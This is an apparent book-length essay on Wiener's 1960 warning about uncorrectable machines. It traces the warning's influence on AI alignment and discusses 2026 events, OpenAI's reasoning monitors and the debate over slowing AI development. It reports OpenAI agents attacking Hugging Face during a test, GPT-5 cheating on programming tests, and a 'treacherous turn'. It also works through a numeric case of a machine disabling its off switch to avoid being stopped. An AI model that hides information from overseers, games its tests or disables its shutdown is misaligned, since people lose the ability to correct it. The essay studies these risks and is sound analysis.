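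OpenAI has since set itself deadlines. Automatic monitors now read the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff who are as unsure as they were in June, when they let the test continue, should stop it.

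A response within an hour would have been fast enough for this attack, which took many hours to spread. OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company tuned the system after learning what to look for, and an alert is useful only if staff act on it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

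### A company that doubled its output

Automatic systems can also outpace people without causing a disaster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of code changes each programmer completed, and a colleague normally reviewed each change before the company adopted it.

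The programmers reached the target in ten months. Each active programmer proposed about 21 changes a month in early 2025 and about 44 by April 2026. The share of changes the company adopted fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed flat. If the extra code had been bad, the company would probably have rejected or undone much more of it.

These figures seem to count against Wiener, because the work went twice as fast and nothing obvious went wrong. But the reviewers did not keep up:

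| Share of all changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes more than tripled over the same period, as the company also had more people writing code. For every 100 changes in early 2025, 11 had no human review. By April 2026, those 100 had grown to about 310, of which about 99 had no human review, nine times as many. People commented on more changes than before, but the total number of changes grew faster than the number they commented on.

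The company was producing output faster than people could understand it and relied on other machines to make up for this. Whether that was safe depends on faults that may not have appeared yet. He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they caution that their measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Knight's broken counter went unnoticed for seven years, and such measures would not have revealed the fault before the morning it failed.

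The company may also be unusual. It paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations and found a milder pattern. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. The review rate for "fleet operators" fell below 30 per cent, but it had been only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. People whose work already got little review may therefore have adopted AI most heavily.

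Slow review is tolerable in most programming because a company that finds a fault can restore the previous version. When software spends money or controls equipment, restoring the previous version doesn't undo what the faulty one did. Knight Capital could remove its faulty code, but doing so didn't recover the $460 million it had lost.

### What the choice of cases hides

The cases differ in how much time people had and in whether they could repair the damage:

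| Case | Time available | Time people took | Could they undo the harm? | Wrong purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Minutes | An automatic pause acted before they did | Mostly | Yes, it left out price |
| Knight Capital | 89 minutes before trading, then about a second to stay within the limit | 45 minutes after trading began | No | No, a safeguard was missing |
| Hugging Face | Two weeks after the June alert, then hours | About eight days from the first commands | Partly | Yes |
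| Doubled code output | Unknown, as no serious fault has appeared | Reviews took longer and covered less | Usually | Not as far as anyone knows |

These cases are weak evidence of how often fast machines get out of hand, because regulators investigate a trading system when it loses a fortune and nobody reports on the days when it works. Knight's system normally handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in American shares, and even on 1 August seven of its eight servers processed the new orders correctly until people interfered with them. Estimating the risk would require counting the uneventful days too, at Knight and at every firm like it.

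Some failures also go unreported. The SEC's order mentions Knight's loss of October 2011 because a much larger one followed, and OpenAI described the events of May and June only after its agents had attacked another company. Firms have little reason to publish mistakes that hurt nobody else. The record therefore omits an unknown number of near misses, which would make fast machines look more dangerous, as well as the successes that would make them look safer.

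The harm in these cases also had limits. Share prices recovered, Knight's losses fell mostly on Knight, and OpenAI eventually shut down the models responsible. None of these cases was nearly as serious as the nuclear war that worried Wiener most. They do show that much of the time it takes to correct a machine can pass before the people in charge realise they need to act. A faster off switch would not shorten that delay, which at Knight and OpenAI began before the machines had done any serious damage.

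## Who has quoted the warning, and whether it had influence

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much of what Wiener had worried about in 1960, so he anticipated a real problem. That doesn't show he influenced the people who now work on the value alignment problem, usually called AI alignment. He influenced them only if he changed what they thought or did, directly or through someone who had read him. A citation is weak evidence of this, because researchers often work out an idea first and then look for a distinguished predecessor to cite.

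### A gap of about fifty years

AI researchers argued about Wiener in the 1960s, but his warning seems to have played little part in their work from then until the 2010s. In *Large Language Model Alignment*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023) go straight from Wiener's 1960 article to a 2014 interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They write that researchers did essentially no work on alignment in between. Discussion picked up from 2012, and the number of papers a year then grew from fewer than 20 to over 400.

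"Essentially no work" is a slight overstatement. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, lists studies since 2001 of the danger from superintelligent machines. But its history also has a gap, going from Alan Turing in 1951, Wiener in 1960 and the statistician I. J. Good in 1966 directly to the present century.

One well-known book from the gap is *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in which the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should never let computers make important decisions. According to Just Tech's summary, he thought computers would always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom. Weizenbaum may have drawn on Wiener, but his objection is different. Slowing a machine down enough for people to correct it would answer Wiener's warning but not Weizenbaum's, which applies even if the machine's purpose is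 good. One reviewer complained that the book's harsh accusations against AI researchers obscured its important concerns, so it was not an easy way to get anyone's warnings to those researchers.

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the weakness of the machines. For a long time AI fell so far short of human abilities that people mocked it as "artificial idiot", and researchers cared more about getting it to work. This explanation fits Wiener's remark that human weakness had protected people from their folly. The timing fits too, since interest in alignment grew as the machines improved.

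Cybernetics and AI were also rivals. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, recounts how John McCarthy and three colleagues named the new field when they organised a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. McCarthy wrote in the late 1980s that he had invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics, and that he had not wanted to accept Wiener as a guru or have to argue with him. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, contrast the two programmes and consider recent AI closer to Wiener's. But someone who learned AI in the 1970s may have had little reason to read an old article by Wiener.

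People who studied the ethics of computing in those years mostly had other concerns. Müller lists privacy, data security and the power that comes with access to information. He credits Wiener with warning of AI before it had a name, but supports this with passages from Wiener's 1948 and 1950 books, not from the *Science* article.

The weakness of the machines can explain why few people studied the problem, but not why those who took it up later seem not to have started from Wiener. The rivalry explains that better. A contributor to an online forum about AI risk posted excerpts from the 1960 article and was struck by how much they overlapped with the forum's own discussions, for example of how hard it is to word a wish safely. This surprise suggests that the contributor had not got these ideas from Wiener. Still, this was one reader's reaction, and the writers whose ideas the contributor had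 in mind may have known the article.

### Stuart Russell and the shortened sentence

Wiener's sentence seems to have returned to AI research largely through Stuart Russell and his group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, opens with a shortened version of it. The paper calls it one of the earliest explanations of what goes wrong when a powerful autonomous system has an incorrect objective, and returns to the warning in its conclusion.

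In 2019 Russell contributed the essay "The Purpose Put into the Machine" to *Possible Minds*, a collection of 25 essays edited by John Brockman. The psychologist Steven Pinker, another contributor, calls Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* the "touchstone" for the volume. Russell also paraphrased the warning at a seminar on the collection. Long Now's *The purpose that we put into the machine* records him saying that the machine's purpose has to be the one we desire, "otherwise we’re toast".

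Other writers followed, including Brian Christian, who published a popular history of alignment in 2020. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) introduces the subject with Wiener's sentence and quotes Russell immediately afterwards. *Toward Ethical AIED* (Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes, 2022), the conclusion to a book on AI in education, says that Russell returned to Wiener's observations.

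The wording suggests that some of these writers copied the quotation from one another. In *Science*, Wiener wrote "cannot efficiently interfere". The Berkeley paper, from Russell's group, has "cannot interfere effectively". Gabriel and Ghazavi have the same wording as the Berkeley paper, leave out the same 27 words in the middle and stop at the same point. Two people who shortened a 72-word sentence independently might well cut the same part, but they would be unlikely to change the adverb in the same way. Gabriel and Ghazavi therefore probably took the quotation from the Berkeley paper, unless both publications copied an earlier misquotation.

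Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes used yet another text, which must have been a reprint, because they cite pages 81 and 88, while the article occupies pages 1355 to 1358 of *Science*. They usually misspell Wiener's name as "Weiner".

If writers copy the sentence from one another, more people quote it than have read the article. Citation counts would then be a poor measure of Wiener's influence, though they may be a fair measure of Russell's.

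### What the quotations leave out

The versions differ most in what they keep of Wiener's conditions:

| Source | Words about interfering | Says the action is fast and irrevocable? | Keeps the "colorful imitation"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener in *Science* | "cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it" | Yes | Yes |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | "cannot interfere effectively" | No | No |
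| Gabriel and Ghazavi | "cannot interfere effectively" | No | No |
| Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes | "cannot interfere once we have started it" | Yes | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues | "cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it" | Yes | Yes |
| Critch and Russell | None | No | No |

The Berkeley version still applies only to machines that people can't interfere with effectively. But it leaves out Wiener's reason, which is that the machine's action is so fast and irrevocable, so readers have to supply their own. In a paper about powerful autonomous systems, the obvious reason is that the machine is too powerful or too clever to stop. This makes Wiener's sentence look closer to present-day worries than it was. The cut also hides other ways to avoid the danger, because a reader who doesn't know that speed is the problem won't think of slowing the machine down.

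Critch and Russell quote only "the purpose put into the machine" and say that Wiener located the risk in the difficulty of matching this purpose to what people actually prefer. They omit his condition that the machine's action is fast and irreversible, which turns his warning into a general demand for correct goals.

The missing clause would have suited their own paper. They tell a story in which automated companies increasingly trade with one another because this is faster than trading with companies that still employ people. Human leaders struggle to follow what is happening, and by the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, they can't stop the companies without giving up basic necessities. The companies have the wrong objectives, but people fail to correct them mainly because they understand the problem too late.

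Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes leave out "efficiently", which instead makes the warning narrower. If people "cannot interfere" with a machine, nobody can stop it at all, so the warning would no longer cover Wiener's bottle factory, whose owner had a working switch.

Despite this slip, Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes pay more attention to time than anyone else in the table apart from Wiener. They quote his example of the car and the wall, and describe a growing gap between what machines can do and how well people can keep up. They also apply the idea to social media, reporting Russell's argument that a program rewarded for clicks may push people towards more predictable and more extreme opinions, which make clicks easier to get. They add that people may not realise in time how the program is changing them. Changing someone's opinions may take years, so this case resembles the bottle factory more than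 the car.

Shen and colleagues quote Wiener's sentence in full, but their comment on it is only about matching a machine's objectives to human purposes and doesn't mention speed.

The shortened versions don't badly misrepresent Wiener's overall views. In a 1964 interview he did not limit his advice to fast machines, so it is reasonable to attribute the general demand to him. The *Science* sentence is a poor source for it, though, because Wiener specified there when the demand applies.

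### Source or precursor

The best evidence that the warning had influence comes from the Berkeley group. Russell has used it for years, named an essay after it and co-wrote a paper that formally treats the problem Wiener described. At the least, Wiener gave him a clear statement of the problem and a memorable phrase for it.

But the methods in the 2016 paper came from other sources. The paper builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works out what someone wants by watching what they do. Russell had written about this technique in 1998. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also draw on the economics of employers and employees, and cite Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B." Their robot, like the one in the off-switch game, starts out unsure of its purpose, which was not Wiener's solution.

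Russell also had his own examples of a wrong purpose. The 2010 edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig describes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt, and so does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Russell therefore understood the problem several years before the Berkeley paper, although he may have read Wiener even earlier.

Several people could easily have reached this idea independently. Wiener told the story of the monkey's paw, while the Berkeley paper uses the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. People have told stories about badly worded wishes for centuries, and anyone who knows one and works with machines that follow instructions might draw Wiener's conclusion. Turing and Good also gave their own warnings. Without Wiener's article, histories of AI risk would lack a good quotation, but the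 field might look much the same.

The Marginalian (2019) says that the ideas in Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* influenced the digital pioneers who shaped today's technology. That is plausible for some of them, but the claim concerns a different work and a loosely defined group of people. *Possible Minds* seems like stronger evidence, because 25 essayists, including leading AI researchers, responded to the same book, starting with Seth Lloyd in "Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever". However, the collection was built around Wiener, so the essays show that he seemed worth discussing in 2019, not that he had shaped the essayists' earlier work.

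The influence of Wiener's work on feedback is much easier to find than that of his warning, and recent papers still cite him for it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow with explaining goals in terms of feedback. *When control meets large language models* (2026), which applies control theory to the systems behind chatbots, lists *Cybernetics* among its references, along with Samuel's checkers paper.

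Wiener may have most affected work on AI safety through his general account of feedback, which entered engineering early and stayed there. Engineers who treat human oversight as a feedback loop, and ask how old the overseer's information is, are using ideas he helped to spread, even if they have never heard of his 1960 article. AI researchers seem to have largely neglected the article's warning for about half a century.

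The warning may have been more influential than its lack of citations suggests. People pick up ideas from teachers and conversations and forget where they came from, and researchers who wanted to keep their distance from cybernetics had a reason not to name Wiener, its founder. Still, there is little evidence that the 1960 article led anyone to start working on alignment. Russell is the most likely exception, and a record of when he first read the article would help settle whether it did so for him.

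## How far the warning matches later arguments for AI risk

By 1960 Wiener held four premises that recur in later arguments for AI risk. A machine may pursue a stated goal literally, people may not understand how it works, it may act before they can respond, and it may be impossible to have a servant that is both fully intelligent and fully obedient. Several later writers add that a capable machine may act to stop people from correcting it, and this changes which remedies will work.

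### Good and the intelligence explosion

Before Wiener's article appeared, the statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

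Good's advice is close to Wiener's advice about purpose. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* says that Wiener's concerns have "no doubt" influenced later ones, but Good's advice can't have come from an article that Wiener published the following year. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes an even earlier warning, from 1951, in which Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

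Good (1966) later defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, and people would fall far behind. Good concluded that it would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition puts people in the position of Wiener's Roman slaveholder, who relies on a cleverer slave and can't judge his advice.

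The problem of speed is also worse in Good's argument, because the machines themselves change too fast for people to follow. Suppose a machine takes 12 months to design its successor, the successor takes six months to design the next one, and the time keeps halving. If people need three months to understand each new machine, they can keep up with the first three redesigns, which take 21 months. The fourth takes six weeks, and the machines finish it and all later redesigns within three months of the third.

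The example assumes that each redesign is quicker than the last. If better machines are also harder to improve, later redesigns may take longer and people may catch up.

Wiener had part of this idea. In *Science*, he wrote that the human brain outdoes machines at the higher levels of logic because it can "modify itself into a new machine". In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he described a game-playing machine that continually turns into a different machine as it learns. He also sketched how a machine might reproduce itself. An engineer could feed random electrical noise into a machine, use the statistics of its output to work out how it would respond to any input, and then build another machine that behaves the same way.

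Wiener did not describe a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next. A copy of a machine is no better than the original at making copies, and a program that gets better at checkers doesn't get better at writing checkers programs. Samuel came closer to this idea in 1964, when he told *Fortune* to expect programs that would design more powerful machines.

Good (1962) also remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

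### Omohundro, Bostrom and the off switch

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even an AI system with a harmless goal could do harm, because some intermediate steps, such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, help with almost any goal. He called the tendencies to take these steps "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

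The argument doesn't require a machine to fear death or enjoy power. Suppose a program picks whichever action it calculates will best achieve its goal. It will achieve less if someone switches it off, so it gives a high score to actions that keep it running. Actions that bring in money or computing power also score highly, since the program could use either for almost anything.

Wiener's bottle factory would be much more dangerous if its program could predict what the owner will do. In Wiener's version, the owner can stop production as soon as he learns about the unsold bottles. But a program that can predict this may calculate that it can make more bottles by hiding the sales figures from him.

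The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates with people while it is too weak to resist them, because that is the best way to keep running. It stops cooperating once it is strong enough to get its way. Wiener saw that a test could mislead people if it was too short or used the wrong rules. If Bostrom is right, a machine might also pass a good test because it recognizes that it is being tested.

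Bostrom disagrees with Wiener's claim that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could therefore be extremely intelligent and still have serving people as its only goal. The difficulty is giving it that goal and knowing that one has succeeded. The only part of Wiener's comparison with slavery that still applies is that the master can't evaluate what the slave tells him.

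The argument about drives applies only to machines that have more than a goal. A program that considers only moves on a checkers board never evaluates a plan to protect its power supply, however well it plays. To resist correction, a machine has to represent the people who can stop it, predict what they will do, and have some way to affect them. Samuel's program had none of these abilities, so Wiener had little reason to expect resistance from the machines he knew.

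### Writing down what people value

Wiener treated a wrong purpose mainly as a failure of communication between people and machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000, argues that the purpose is far too complicated to write down. He illustrates this in "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) with a story about a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The man asks a wishing machine to get her far away from the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body out, which fulfils the wish as he stated it.

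He could also ask for her to be alive, but then she might come out badly burned, and each correction leaves something else unsaid. Yudkowsky concluded that a wishing machine is safe only if it shares all the values its user would use to judge the result. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), he added that leaving out even one value could be disastrous. If a machine preserved every human value except the dislike of repetition, it might give people the same perfect experience forever.

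Wiener came close to this in *God and Golem*. He wrote that a learning machine can take over a task only if success has a clear, objective test, as in checkers. Without one, the task is like the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. He warned that finding a sharp test for good performance raises many problems. But he suggested writing national survival into the rules of the war game, as though the right list of additions might be fairly short.

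Yudkowsky's argument seems weaker against today's language models than against a machine that has only its instructions. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has a good idea that people want their mothers out of burning buildings alive. The difficulty is getting it to act on this knowledge, and the programming experiments with contradictory tests show that it sometimes doesn't.

Not all later writers trace their ideas to Wiener. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

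Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is closest to Wiener's sentence. Russell objects to the standard way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective to optimize. He combines Wiener's worry about wrong purposes with Omohundro's about resistance. He points out that a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. His remedy, as in the off-switch game, is a machine that remains unsure what people want.

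### Goals that nobody wrote down

Wiener's phrase "the purpose put into the machine" implies that the machine's purpose is the one people put there. A trained system may end up with a different one. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in a building where every exit has a green door, and rewards it for reaching an exit. The robot may learn to head for green doors instead, since this earns the same reward. In another building, it might stop at a green cupboard instead of an exit.

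The engineers in this example asked for the right thing. Studying their instructions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it lies in what the robot learned from them. So people have to find out which purpose the machine acquired, as well as being sure of the one they stated.

Wiener described an early version of this problem in 1954, when he warned that a chess machine might drift into a different task if its designer let experience change the rules. That designer could prevent the drift by fixing the rules in advance, but nobody can fix a goal in advance without knowing that the machine might learn it. Wiener also partly anticipated the problem when he said that a learning machine absorbs some of its policy from its opponents. By policy he meant the machine's way of playing, though, and the machine was still trying to win.

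### Two ways for correction to fail

In Wiener's examples, correction fails because people are slow or uninformed. Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell add that a machine may also prevent correction if doing so helps it achieve its objective.

Suppose a machine will score 100 points if it finishes its job and none if people switch it off first. There is a 30 per cent chance that they will, so its expected score is 70 if it leaves the switch alone. If it can disable the switch for a penalty of 5 points, its expected score is 95. A machine that simply picks the option with the higher expected score will disable the switch.

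Slowing the machine down doesn't change either number, as long as it still gets its points at the end of the job. Better information can make the problem worse. If people get better at noticing when the machine is on a harmful course, the chance that they switch it off might rise to 60 per cent. Leaving the switch alone is then worth only 40 points, and the machine gains 55 points by disabling it instead of 25.

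Better information does help if it also reveals the attempt on the switch. In the original case, the machine gains nothing by trying if people catch the attempt and stop the machine at least 26 per cent of the time. Once the risk of a shutdown rises to 60 per cent, they have to catch at least 58 per cent of attempts. Slower machines would give people longer to catch each attempt. But a machine that expects to be caught might do nothing suspicious until its chances improve.

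| Premise | Did Wiener have it? | Would slower machines and faster information help? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine pursues a stated goal literally | Yes | Yes, people could change the goal in time |
| People don't understand what it is doing | Yes | Yes, if they can learn it at all |
| It acts too fast | Yes | Yes |
| It is too clever for its supervisor to judge | Yes | Only partly |
| It designs better machines | Partly | Yes, if people get enough time with each new one |
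| It resists correction | No | Only if people catch the attempt |
| It deceives people | No | Only if some of the information is beyond its control |
| It learns a goal that nobody chose | Partly | Only if people can detect the goal |

Wiener's own remedy, making certain that the machine has the right purpose, holds up better than the alternatives he never listed, because a machine with the right purpose gains nothing by resisting a correction that serves that purpose. But he required this certainty only for fast and irrevocable actions. If machines may resist correction, slow actions require it too, since a slow machine may have plenty of time to get around its off switch.

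There is much less evidence for resistance than for late correction. OpenAI's staff succeeded in shutting down the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described those agents in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group". Such sacrifice is the opposite of self-protection, but it fits Omohundro's reasoning, because an agent that shares a goal with a thousand others may achieve more of it by giving itself up.

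### Objections in *Possible Minds*

Several contributors to *Possible Minds* doubted the later arguments, and some doubted Wiener too. Pinker makes the most detailed case in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he argues that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. In humans the two come together because evolution produced a competitive animal that reasons, but a machine could be far cleverer than people and have no wish to dominate anyone.

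This is a good objection to the idea that a machine would seek power because it is intelligent. Bostrom agrees, since he too separates intelligence from goals. But it doesn't answer Omohundro's argument that a machine would acquire resources because they help it do the job people gave it.

Pinker thinks the story of the literal-minded machine contradicts itself, because it requires an AI clever enough to rewire people's brains but too stupid to understand what they meant by happiness. He argues that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so engineers could hardly forget to include it.

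Bostrom had already answered that a machine may fully understand what its programmers meant and still pursue what they wrote, because that is its goal. Similarly, an accountant who finds a loophole usually knows what the legislature intended. Pinker is right that machines often do what people mean. But clear instructions nearly ended GPT-5's cheating on short programming problems and not on larger tasks, where misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation of the cheating.

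People also dispute whether a machine would pursue one goal so single-mindedly. Amodei has called this a hidden assumption of the case for AI risk. A reader of *On the Adolescence of Technology* objected on the forum LessWrong that it is "a carefully argued conclusion". The nuclear war games give Amodei some support, since the models' choices changed with the language or the wording. But even without one lifelong goal, a system could do a great deal of harm in the few days it spends pursuing one task.

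Pinker also finds it absurd that people would hand control to a machine without testing it. However, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Testing is a sensible precaution only if the test can't do serious damage, and it is less informative if the machine behaves differently afterwards. Pinker's general point still has force, because engineers catch most faults before release and have every reason to look for them.

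Pinker's reply to anyone who imagines an all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off is "Don't build one." He thinks an AI would be helpless unless people gave it control over much of the physical world. But people may give it control bit by bit, because each step is useful. They have already connected AI agents to software, money and the internet. Pinker wrote that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab, which was true in 2019. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's internal services.

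His stronger argument is that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, so a machine can't acquire it faster just by running an algorithm faster. This limits Good's intelligence explosion, because a machine that designs a drug still has to wait to see whether patients get better or worse. The limit is much looser in programming or trading, where a machine can try something and see the result within a second. Software could therefore advance much faster than medicine.

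Pinker finds a tension in Wiener's thought. Wiener believed that a healthy society corrects itself through feedback, since information from its members affects how leaders govern. Pinker argues that such a society can therefore adapt its laws and customs to control new technology, and that prophecies of doom underestimate this ability. He points out that repression has depended much more on laws and institutions than on technology. But Wiener also knew that feedback fails when it arrives too late. Pinker's confidence is reasonable where a society has years to respond, as it did with cameras and telephones.

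The physicist Seth Lloyd and the roboticist Rodney Brooks both think that Wiener misjudged how technology would develop. In *Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*, Lloyd (2019) credits Wiener with ideas that led directly to today's neural networks, but says he went wrong when he extended cybernetics to people. Around 1950, for example, Wiener thought that artificial limbs controlled by their wearers' nerve signals were imminent. Brooks argues that Wiener wrote just before people went from understanding machines and animals as physical processes to understanding them as computation.

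Such mistakes are a reason to distrust Wiener's forecasts. They weaken his warning less, because it concerns what people should do if they use a machine that is too fast to correct and includes no prediction of when they will have one. Brooks's criticism may also help explain what is missing from the warning. Someone who thinks of a machine as a device that corrects its errors will worry about delay and bad targets, but is less likely to imagine a program that models its operator and acts on predictions of what the operator will do.

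George Dyson, a historian of technology, supported Wiener on opacity. He proposed a law that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. Dyson pointed out that people can still build something without understanding it, so the law is less comforting than it may seem to those who take it to mean that nobody can build a dangerous intelligence until someone understands intelligence. Samuel had done so on a small scale when he built a program that played checkers better than he understood the game.

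Russell's essay in the collection takes the warning further by arguing, as *Human Compatible* does, for machines that are uncertain about what people want. That could answer Pinker's point that engineers will build sensible machines, because Russell tells them what to build. But he would probably add that engineers who still use fixed objectives aren't building such machines yet.

### The debate on pace in 2026

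At the end of his article, Wiener rejected the assumption that people should use new powers as fast as they can. AI companies and governments were arguing about much the same question in 2026. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published that September, Amodei proposed slowing the rate at which companies improve their models, so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Wiener had likewise asked that people's understanding of machines keep pace with the machines' performance, though the resemblance doesn't show that Amodei had read him.

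Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, which is Good's premise. His second was the July attack on Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That is a forecast by the head of one company, and the attack alone can't establish it.

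In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politicians facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Wiener also worried about mismatched time scales, but he ended his article with scientists, whose work has consequences after their deaths. Amodei was worried about consequences that might arrive before a legislature could vote.

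In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to employees', companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He compares looking for dangerous behavior in that period's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (working out what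 goes on inside a model).

Delay alone addresses only the problem Wiener described. If a machine might resist or deceive people, another year helps only if they use it to make that less likely or to get better at detecting it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both supported Amodei, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right."

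The two governments whose agreement mattered most were less receptive. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Both objections treat speed as an advantage in a contest. Wiener would presumably have replied that being first with a machine is of little use to a country that can't correct it. That reply is weaker if a rival will build the same machine anyway, which is one reason Amodei wants an international agreement.

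Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei could be right about the risk whatever his motives, but those motives are a good reason not to let him or his competitors decide how fast is safe.

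Amodei (2026) accepted part of this criticism in a sequel on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he conceded that self-regulation is not enough because one company that breaks the rules could endanger the public. Under his principles, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, although Amodei didn't say what those levels should be.

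The waiting period directly addresses Good's explosion. In the earlier example, people fell behind when the fourth redesign took only six weeks. A 90-day wait would give them roughly the three months they need with each new machine, however fast the machines could work. They would still fall behind with a 14-day wait, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic adopted for itself. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

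Others thought a slowdown was not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

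In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he thinks Amodei merely asserts that care and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful systems. He considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate".

The value of waiting depends on which of them is right. If people can learn within 90 days what a new model will do, the proposal meets Wiener's demand that understanding keep pace with performance. But they may know no more after 90 days than at the start if the model can hide what it will do.
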